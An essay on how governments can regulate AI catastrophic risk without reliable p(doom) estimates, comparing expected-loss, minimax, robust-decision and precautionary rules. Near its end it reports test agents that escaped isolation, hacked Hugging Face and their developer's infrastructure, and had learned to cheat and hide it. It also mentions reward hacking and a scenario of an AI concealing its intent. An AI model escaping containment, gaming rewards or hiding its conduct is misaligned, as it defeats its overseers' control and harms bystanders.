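In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that people should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee where it will lead. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can do better with AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. On this view, extinction is "a distant possibility, just like every other future" and deserves no special attention. He added that people who argue about the future at length tend to grow gloomier, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a changed society would hold together.

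Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander looked for a better argument behind Cowen's words and rejected each one he found. First, someone might start from the fact that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, but Alexander could start instead from the dozen or so times that, by his count, a cleverer human species replaced an earlier one. Second, someone might list a hundred things the aliens could want, such as converts or uranium, and give "they kill everyone" a 1% chance. But anyone can lengthen such a list, and nothing makes its items equally likely. Third, someone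 might treat whatever is unproven as impossible. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although they also had no evidence that it didn't.

The point about lists damages Cowen's argument the most. Any scenario described in enough detail is unlikely, but "AI causes human extinction" covers many detailed scenarios, which could together be likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this argument in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*. He accepts Cowen's agnosticism about nearly all technology, including AI in the short term, but he expects most outcomes to be terrible once AI systems pass a certain level of intelligence, even if many of the details people imagine are wrong. That claim needs its own evidence about AI, because ignorance of the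 future supports it no more than it supports Cowen's position.

The objection to lists also applies to Alexander's rule that total ignorance means 50%, because "doom" and "no doom" are a list with two items. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, instead divided the possibilities by how atoms could be arranged. Most arrangements contain no human beings, so someone with no idea how the atoms will end up should think doom almost certain. A person who is totally ignorant could therefore arrive at 1%, 50% or nearly 100%, depending on how they divide up the future. The objection doesn't apply to Alexander's own figure of 33%, because he says he reached it by thinking about AI for a long time.

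Cowen expected great disruption, with the good considerably outweighing the bad, but he did not write that everything would be fine. He had also helped to pay for research on making AI do what people intend. Alexander did not quote another of his arguments. To a critic who might ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, Cowen answered that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. Most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he thought that at least the slow change was about to end whatever anyone did about AI. He argued that a country that stopped AI would still face an unpredictable future, but without AI's benefits, which might include help against other threats to human survival. He also feared that China would take the lead, and he thought international cooperation was impossible.

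These are claims about what would happen after a halt, and if they are true, they are good reasons to go ahead. But they conflict with radical agnosticism, because someone who believes that nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology has no basis for expecting more good than harm from it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply observed that real uncertainty should temper optimism as well as pessimism.

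### Regulating without a number

Two months after the essay, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) linked to an interview with Cowen. According to the episode's description, he argued that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks uncertainty about a risk should not prevent regulation. His paper *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) describes a hypothetical government agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm. They cannot quantify the risk precisely, but most researchers in the field think the technology is remarkably dangerous. Tokson sees no reason why the agency should have to wait for a precise figure before acting. Governments have acted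 on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, although he grants that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Tokson objects that their principle about controversial beliefs would rule out much of existing law. The objection works against the principle as they state it, but not against their more moderate view that drastic rules need a better justification than mild ones.

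Tokson also argues that experts' estimates have some basis. An analyst can split extinction by AI into three parts: people build an AI system more capable than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, and it wipes them out. Each part has precedents. Programs already outplay people at chess and Go. One AI system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data instead, because that was quickest. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson says the analyst need only multiply her estimates for the three parts to get an overall probability.

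The precedents show that such things can happen, but they do not supply the numbers to multiply. The extinction rate, for instance, measures how much faster species are disappearing than before, but an analyst would need the proportion of species that died out after meeting a more capable one.

Tokson argues more convincingly that regulators don't need a precise estimate. He accepts that they might reject a rule if they thought the benefits lost would outweigh the harm prevented, even when both were uncertain. A worked example shows how much they need to know to make that judgement.

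### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a government must choose among three policies. Unrestrained development of advanced AI does no great harm in a benign world but ends in catastrophe in a dangerous one. The table gives invented losses for each policy, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss in a benign world | Loss in a dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Cheap safeguards | 5 | 400 |
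| Halt | 60 | 50 |

The safeguards cost little and prevent more than half of the harm. A halt prevents the catastrophe, but people lose the benefits of AI. This loss is slightly smaller in the dangerous world, where AI would bring fewer benefits.

If p is the probability that the world is dangerous, the expected losses are

- carry on: 1,000p
- safeguards: 5(1 − p) + 400p = 5 + 395p
- halt: 60(1 − p) + 50p = 60 − 10p.

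Safeguards have a lower expected loss than carrying on when 5 + 395p < 1,000p, that is, when p is above 5/605 (about 0.8%). A halt has a lower expected loss than safeguards when 60 − 10p < 5 + 395p, that is, when p is above 55/405 (about 13.6%). These thresholds are break-even probabilities, at which the two options compared have the same expected loss.

The government does not need to know p, only where it lies in relation to 0.8% and 13.6%. An adviser who says 1% and another who says 12% differ by a factor of twelve, but both should recommend safeguards. A smaller disagreement can matter more. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the danger at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei at 10–25%. If those were estimates of p, both ranges would include 13.6%, so neither would tell the government whether to stop at safeguards. (Published figures may be lower than p, because some forecasters already allow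 for safeguards that they expect.)

Alexander asked Cowen whether his "distant possibility" meant 33%, 5–10% or 1%. Given these losses, someone who meant 33% should want a halt, someone who meant 1–10% should want safeguards, and only someone who meant less than 0.8% should want to carry on without them. The question was therefore fair, though Cowen could have answered with a range.

People often say that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is high enough to worry about. For example, a commenter on Hanania's post about AI experts argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to make extinction far less likely. The table tests this claim.

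| Policy | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20.0 | 170.0 |
| Cheap safeguards | 12.9 | 72.2 |
| Halt | 59.8 | 58.3 |

At 2% the government should adopt safeguards, and at 17% it should halt. At either figure, safeguards are better than carrying on. If safeguards were the only proposal before a parliament, members who believed either figure should vote for them, but they would disagree about a proposal to close down the industry.

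The commenter gives a reason the stronger claim could be true. If AI never becomes much more capable than people, it will not kill everyone, but it will not cure all diseases either. Perhaps most of the worlds without a catastrophe are like that, so a halt would forgo much less than people think. If the loss from a halt in the benign world were 12 instead of 60, the break-even probability between safeguards and a halt would fall to just under 2%, and both figures would favour a halt. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how much good a safe AI would do, which a p(doom) does not include.

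Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants people to stop trading p(doom) figures. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he proposes that they instead compare the least drastic policy each thinks would be sufficient. Some respondents ask who would carry out the policy, since a treaty is very different from a rule for American companies. Others point out that several policies might be enough together though none is enough alone, and that the answer depends on a person's model of AI just as much as a p(doom) does. The last objection is right, but people who compare policies have to discuss what each would cost and prevent, and the table shows that these matter as much as the probability.

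### Rules that use no probabilities

Officials who think that nobody can justify even a rough value of p can use a rule called minimax loss, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. They find the worst loss that each option could bring and choose the option for which it is smallest. (Tokson uses the name "maximin", which is the same rule stated in terms of benefits.) The worst losses in the table are 1,000 for carrying on, 400 for safeguards and 60 for a halt, so these officials would halt.

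Another statistician, Leonard Savage, suggested in 1951 looking at regret instead. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same world. In the dangerous world the smallest possible loss is 50, so carrying on has a regret of 1,000 − 50 = 950.

| Policy | Regret in a benign world | Regret in a dangerous world | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 950 | 950 |
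| Cheap safeguards | 5 | 350 | 350 |
| Halt | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Officials who minimise their worst regret would also halt.

The usual objection to minimax loss is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. If the chance of a dangerous world were one in a billion, the expected loss from carrying on would be a millionth of a unit, yet an official following the rule would still accept a loss of 60 to avoid it. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York who is offered an excellent one in Chicago. Under this rule he has to turn it down because the plane to Chicago might crash.

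Tokson tries to avoid such results by applying the rule only where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but officials need at least a rough idea of a risk's probability to know that it is nontrivial. The rule also recommends much more than he asks for. He praises SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required basic safety measures from the developers of the most advanced AI models, and which the state's governor vetoed later that month. The bill was much closer to cheap safeguards than to a halt. Minimax loss selects safeguards, with a worst-case loss of 400 against 1,000 for carrying on, only if a halt is not an option.

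The result also depends on which worlds the officials list. Cowen expects AI to help against other dangers. Harford reports that AIRO's language models estimated an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and such dangers account for the part of that not due to AI. Suppose the officials add a third world, in which a pandemic is coming that advanced AI could stop. In that world they lose nothing by carrying on, 100 with safeguards that slow the research, and 1,200 with a halt. The worst loss and the worst regret from a halt are now both 1,200. Under both rules the officials would switch to safeguards, however improbable the pandemic was.

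Under minimax regret, an option nobody wants can also change the choice between the others. Suppose that, in the two original worlds, a company proposes a crash programme to speed AI up, with a gain of 400 in the benign world and a loss of 2,000 in the dangerous one. The officials reject it because its worst regret is 1,950. But they must now measure every regret in the benign world against a gain of 400. The worst regret becomes 460 for a halt and 405 for safeguards, so officials who were going to halt choose safeguards instead. Critics think this is irrational, since neither the halt nor the safeguards have changed. A defender can answer that the proposal revealed how much people would give up by stopping.

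### A range of probabilities

Few officials are completely ignorant about p, and they may be willing to say that it lies between 0.4% and 12%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports figures close to these for the median superforecaster and the upper quartile of AI experts, respectively, in the 2022 tournament. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the theory behind a rule for such cases. The officials calculate each option's expected loss at every probability in the range, then choose the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. Here they need to check only the two ends of the range.

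| Policy | Expected loss at 0.4% | Expected loss at 12% | Worst in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4.0 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| Cheap safeguards | 6.6 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Halt | 60.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 |

Officials who use the range would choose safeguards, although the same losses led to a halt under minimax loss. Under minimax loss, officials judge the safeguards as if the world were certain to be dangerous. When they use the range, they give the dangerous world a chance of at most 12%, and even at 12% the safeguards are slightly better than a halt.

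The choice therefore depends on the top of the range, and the officials would have to halt if it rose above about 13.9%. A quarter of the AI researchers in the survey that Hanania reproduces gave 25% or more, and with 25% as the upper limit the worst result for safeguards would be nearly 104. With Yampolskiy's 99.99% it would be about 400, as under minimax loss. Somebody has to decide which estimates are reasonable enough to include, and no forecaster has a track record on extinction to guide that decision. Critics also say the rule is too cautious, because one alarming estimate at the edge of the range counts for more than a hundred reassuring ones in the middle.

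Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The safeguards in the table narrowly fail the second test, because they lose 5 in the benign world. If they also prevented everyday faults in AI systems, and so gained 5 there instead, they would be better than carrying on at every probability, including zero, and nobody would need a forecast to adopt them.

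A reader of the essay asked whether governments should also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high. The improved safeguards would help in the sense that they would be better than nothing at any value of p. But if p were above about 15.7%, a halt would be better still, and the safeguards alone would not be enough.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have written a less formal rule, the precautionary principle, into treaties and environmental laws. It has a weak and a strong form. Under the well-known weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This version leaves open which measures to take. Tokson reaches a very similar conclusion about AI, which someone can accept even if they think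 p(doom) figures are worthless.

The strong form of the principle forbids any activity that might do serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in 1998, comes close to this by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under such a rule, the government would halt AI development until developers demonstrated that the world is benign.

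The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until no doubts remain protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A government that bans nuclear power may cause people to burn more coal. In each case the precaution might itself do serious harm, so the principle forbids it too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others. The principle would also forbid halting AI if there is any chance that AI could stop a future pandemic.

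The strong form of the principle is consistent if it applies only to new activities, because a regulator who forbids something then never has to prove that forbidding it is safe. But this limit does not explain why deaths from a new drug should matter more than deaths from the lack of one.

Under Sunstein's narrower rule, officials who cannot assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic dangers may choose the option with the least bad worst case. They must also consider the cost of the precaution and any dangers it creates, and prefer the cheapest precaution that works. He does not claim that this settles every case. In the table of two worlds, the officials would have to decide whether a loss of 400 still counts as a catastrophe, and whether to accept a guaranteed loss of 50 or 60 to avoid it.

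In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, set out when this kind of caution is reasonable. The people choosing must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes purely invented scenarios. These conditions help show where people disagree about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are no reliable probabilities. Cowen would deny that the gains matter little, since he expects immense benefits from AI. Others doubt that extinction by AI is a realistic outcome.

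### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems such as climate change, where experts dispute the models as well as the probabilities. They set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan, as they usually do.

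1. With the officials, the analysts list the goals, the available options, the facts nobody is sure of, and one or more models of how these are connected. They also agree on what counts as acceptable performance.
2. They use a computer to test each option against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without giving the combinations probabilities.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures of an option have in common.
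4. They change the option, or design a new one, to cope with those conditions. Often they add a sign to watch for and a response to make if it appears.
5. They test the options again and show the officials what each one gives up. The officials then judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

In one application, Lempert's team examined the long-term plan of a water agency in Southern California. The plan did badly mainly when a much drier climate coincided with scarcer imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could prepare for that combination without first settling how likely it was.

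Suppose, using the invented losses, that an option is acceptable if its expected loss is no more than 20 above the best option's. When the analysts test values of p from 0 to 100%, they find that carrying on is acceptable up to about 4.1%, safeguards up to about 18.5%, and a halt from about 8.6% upwards. Safeguards are therefore acceptable at both 2% and 17%, although they are the best option only at 2%. This gives some support to the commenter under Hanania's post, since one policy would serve both groups tolerably well.

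The analysts then vary how well the safeguards work. If p is 12%, the safeguards stay acceptable as long as the loss in the dangerous world is at most 620. They fail when the danger is fairly probable and they prevent little of the harm.

To deal with that combination, the analysts design a plan that starts with the same safeguards and moves to a halt if a warning sign appears. Suppose that in a dangerous world the sign appears in time in 80% of cases and cuts the loss from 400 to 100. In a benign world there is a false alarm in 10% of cases, and the loss is then 60 instead of 5. The average losses are

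- benign world: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5
- dangerous world: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 400 = 160.

This plan is acceptable for any p up to about 44%, so people with very different estimates could support it. But if the warning never came in time, the loss in the dangerous world would be 400 again, and false alarms would make the plan slightly worse than the plain safeguards.

Officials using this method must still judge whether p is above 44%, but that is easier than judging whether it is nearer 2% or 17%. The result also depends on the chosen standard of acceptability. If the limit were 10 instead of 20, plain safeguards would be acceptable only up to a p of about 16%, so they would no longer suit someone who believed p was 17%. Officials cannot treat the share of test runs in which a plan fails as its probability of failing, because the analysts chose which runs to include.

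AI is harder to plan for than water supply. Hydrologists have checked their models of rivers and groundwater against decades of measurements, so a thousand runs give planners information about what could go wrong. Nobody has a tested model of how very capable AI systems behave. Analysts could still run a thousand combinations of guesses and learn which guesses matter most to the choice of policy. But a plan that worked in every combination might still fail in a way that none of the guesses included.

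## The argument for acting on identified risks

Officials who have no tested model of very capable AI can still act on faults that people have already found in today's systems. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Present evidence supports a causal pathway from AI to some serious harms.
2. For some of these harms, there are measures that are worth their cost across a wide range of probabilities.
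3. Nobody can provide an exhaustive quantification of AI's risks, and waiting for one costs lives or money.

Therefore, governments and companies should take those measures now.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, since even people who quote a p(doom) don't claim to have a full list of outcomes. The second is harder to defend. For example, offline backups, which are copies of data that a company keeps disconnected from its network, help after a fire, an ordinary ransomware attack or a break-in by an AI agent. A manager can therefore pay for them without estimating the chance of each event. But she still needs a rough idea of the probabilities, enough to assume that at least one of these events is reasonably likely. If she thought they were all one-in-a-billion events, the backups would be a waste of money.

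Anyone who argues that officials should also ignore unidentified dangers has to claim that worrying about extinction takes attention or money away from identified risks. Harford suspects that it does. He thinks AI companies have distracted people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises, and writes that the most dangerous risks are "the ones you stop paying attention to". In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a test of a similar idea, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 people. People who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. This is evidence against Harford's suspicion about the public. It is weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time to divide between dangers.

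### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the argument furthest, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can and should remain in control of it. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, defining it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*). In practice, this means preparing so that an accident or attack does less damage.

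The main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies or countries. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

Suppose a ban has a 90% chance each year of keeping an AI model away from criminals who would use it for email fraud. The chance that it works for ten years running is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose the criminals have the model, but mail filters, banks' security checks and customers' caution each stop 70% of the attempts that reach them. If the three defences fail independently, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of attempts succeed. A society can tolerate that success rate for fraud, but not for engineered diseases, where one attempt in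 37 might kill millions. For the worst weapons, a government would therefore want to restrict access as well as build defences.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to estimate probabilities. They think things are as likely to turn out more extreme as less. A median is a poor guide to catastrophes, which may be serious enough to prepare for even if they are unlikely. Resilience partly makes up for this because it prepares people for things to go wrong.

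In October 2026 they stated their position on catastrophes more fully in a note above their reposted essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They complained that the culture around p(doom) harms a broader idea of safety, and promised to make the case for a "big tent" safety movement. They think warnings of extinction are mistaken but accept that they are sincere, and they agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They credit effective altruists' expected-value calculations with exposing how little governments spend on preventing pandemics, but object to extending those calculations to the distant future and to extinction by AI.

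The risks Narayanan and Kapoor identify include very large ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. Narayanan and Kapoor find the wording somewhat exaggerated but think security researchers should study the possibility. Years earlier, Narayanan had taught students that a chain of failures could shut down most of the internet for a long time, with or without AI.

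It is less clear how well prepared they think the world is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan answered that "we have work to do but we're on track". That is hard to reconcile with the view that governments drastically underinvest.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, reached a similar position in a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, who challenged him to a debate about AI on 20 September 2026. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers formal debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including human bodies.

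But Pinker also takes some dangers from AI seriously. IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarised the letter, lists them as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks careful safety engineering would prevent these if it included independent oversight, accountability and human control, and that stories of doom do nothing to prevent them. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The second admission is awkward for his proposal because the engineers he relies on mostly work for those companies.

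Alexander replied with his own open letter. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until a machine is all-powerful. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the exact definition, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, although a cruise ship is larger than a human.

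Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had joined a discussion about why language models could not count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems and Pinker doubted they would, but GPT-4 solved them easily.

Alexander has the better argument in this part of the exchange. A list of identified risks that leaves out a danger because present systems are not capable enough may be out of date within a year. But he has not shown that a more intelligent system would try to kill people or that it would succeed. Pinker's remark about experiments still applies. A system that designed a new disease would need laboratory results to find out whether the disease spread as intended, and people could notice the work or refuse to do it.

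The policies Alexander and Pinker support overlap more than their letters suggest. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants better research on AI safety and an international agreement to slow development. In his November reply, Pinker quotes AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI system kills almost everyone by releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities. If laboratories that sell custom-made DNA checked every order for dangerous sequences, they would obstruct terrorists and might also obstruct that system. Alexander and Pinker would still disagree about whether a system far more intelligent than people would evade the checks.

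### Catastrophic, not existential

"p(Doom) Is Stupid", an article in the Breakthrough Journal, recommends examining the actual pathways to AI catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking claim about it. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarm. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

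Two critics of RAND's study of extinction routes think extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. It found it plausible that an AI system could cause extinction by deliberately heating the climate, because the system might secretly produce huge quantities of very strong greenhouse gases. The critics ask why a system that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads.

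Their question exposes a real inconsistency, and their main point is right for anyone who cares about people alive today. A government has overwhelming reason to prevent a nuclear war started with the help of AI, whether or not anyone would survive it. Someone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors would disagree with them about priorities but still want the same precautions against nuclear war.

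The article is less convincing when it calls misalignment an incoherent idea. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who built or use it. The two writers object that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. But these are separate faults, and both can hurt people. An engineer can prevent the first by training the model to refuse, and can limit the damage from the second by isolating the model, without deciding which fault counts as misalignment.

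### Pandemics: a risk with a price

The history of pandemics is a test of whether better numbers lead to action. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned of a "very real threat" that a respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year.

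Officials could have worked out from these figures whether preparation was worth the money. The world then had about 7.7 billion people and an economy of about $87 trillion. At $2 per person, preparation would have cost about $15 billion a year, and the pandemic would have destroyed over $4 trillion. If preparation halved that loss, it would pay for itself as long as such a pandemic had a yearly probability above about 0.7%, or one in 140 years, even without counting the value of the lives saved. Influenza had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, so a yearly estimate of 1%, 2% or 3% would have been reasonable, and any of these would have justified the spending.

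Most governments did not pay for pandemic preparation before Covid-19, which the World Health Organization later estimated had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions had recommended ways to prepare since the influenza pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Even after Covid-19, they provided only a fraction of the money needed.

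Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparation. Good evidence for this comes from a 2009 study of American disaster spending by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, but found that only spending on relief won votes.

Pandemics show that officials can decide on a precaution without an exact probability. They also show that neither a known pathway nor a good estimate is enough to make governments act. Missing probabilities are therefore probably not the only reason for inaction on AI, and supplying them probably won't be enough to end it.

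The case also shows a weakness in the second premise, because it is only a guess that preparation halves the loss. In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. How well a measure works can matter as much as how likely the danger is, since the break-even probability would rise from 0.7% to about 7% a year if preparation prevented only a twentieth of the economic loss.

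### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, during OpenAI's tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they found ways to communicate. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

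The Breakthrough Journal's explanation does not require that the agents wanted to escape. During training, some agents cheated on their tasks without being caught, and the training process rewarded them for it, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment. It had also deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

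Researchers had foreseen much of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and several colleagues, described reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward without doing the intended task. In 2024 OpenAI reported a small example. When the target computer in a hacking test failed to start, one of OpenAI's models found a badly configured part of the surrounding test system and used it to get the answer. But according to Singal, OpenAI had never anticipated how the agents of 2026 coordinated with one another.

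Neither p(doom) figures nor Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks covered this kind of event. A better estimate probably would not have helped, because OpenAI had already decided that the agents needed isolation and then failed to isolate them properly.

The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes such incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known methods, including standard controls on test environments and continuous monitoring of agents. This fits the second premise, because strong isolation would have stopped the agents even though nobody had predicted how they would cooperate.

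The incident gives less reassurance that companies will do what they know they should. OpenAI had the expertise, the money and an earlier warning. The Korea Times welcomes the outside audits and board oversight that AI companies have accepted voluntarily, and wants Congress to also require them to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially. Without such checks, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has acted on an identified risk or only written it down.

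The Breakthrough Journal compares tests like OpenAI's to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to learn how it fails. OpenAI similarly switched off its safeguards to see what the agents could do. But Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, whereas aircraft makers test prototypes away from towns so that a crash will not hurt people on the ground.

### Dangers without precedents

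Critics of the argument say that a list of identified risks favours dangers that resemble past ones. They can cite the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that biological and nuclear war are real risks "that we really understand", while extinction by AI is a made-up risk made famous by science fiction. Yet no two countries have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so people understand that danger from physics and the effects of single bombs. In 1937, before scientists discovered nuclear fission, a list based on precedents would have left out nuclear weapons.

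*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that although many predictions of a break with the past have been wrong, someone who dismissed every such prediction for that reason could never expect a change larger than those that have already happened. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, and names biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

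Narayanan and Kapoor use a criterion other than precedent, calling a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more observations showed that it wouldn't. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think no amount of observation would remove most of the uncertainty from a 10% estimate of nuclear war. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

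*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI is more like nuclear war than like the asteroid, because the outcome depends on what people will do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects setting speculative risks apart and then giving them low priority. The asteroid supports the second objection. Its risk was speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but astronomers were right to watch it closely and would have been right to plan a deflection if the estimate had kept rising.

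Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, since they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal. On that view, a government should pay for both defences against identified risks and research into speculative ones. How to divide the money between them is still an open question, and the definition does not help answer it.

### Mistakes that allow no second attempt

People usually identify risks by watching things go wrong, which they could not do with extinction.

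In 1942, physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. They had no earlier case to study. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not. The first atomic test went ahead three years later. Acting on identified risks is compatible with this kind of check, because theory can identify or rule out a pathway before any accident.

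However, a calculation can be wrong because the theory behind it is wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers could correct their mistake for the next test, but nobody could have corrected a similar mistake in the 1942 calculations of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

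AI researchers have no theory as good as Bethe's and no guarantee of a warning. In AI 2027, the system waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it kills anyone. In that scenario, officials who relied on incident records would see fewer and fewer problems until the system attacked. Critics can fairly object that a story in which good behaviour is a sign of danger is almost impossible to refute, but researchers can test parts of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned to hide their cheating, which gives some support to the step in which a system conceals what it is doing, but none to the step in which it plans to kill everyone.

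### Hidden probabilities

Governments cannot afford every useful measure, so they have to rank them, and ranking seems to require the probabilities that the argument was supposed to avoid. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people over some period, or 1,000 expected deaths. If an official ranked dangers only by the expected deaths of people now alive, putting this attack ahead of extinction would require believing that the chance of extinction over the same period was below 1 in 8 million, which few critics of p(doom) would claim to know.

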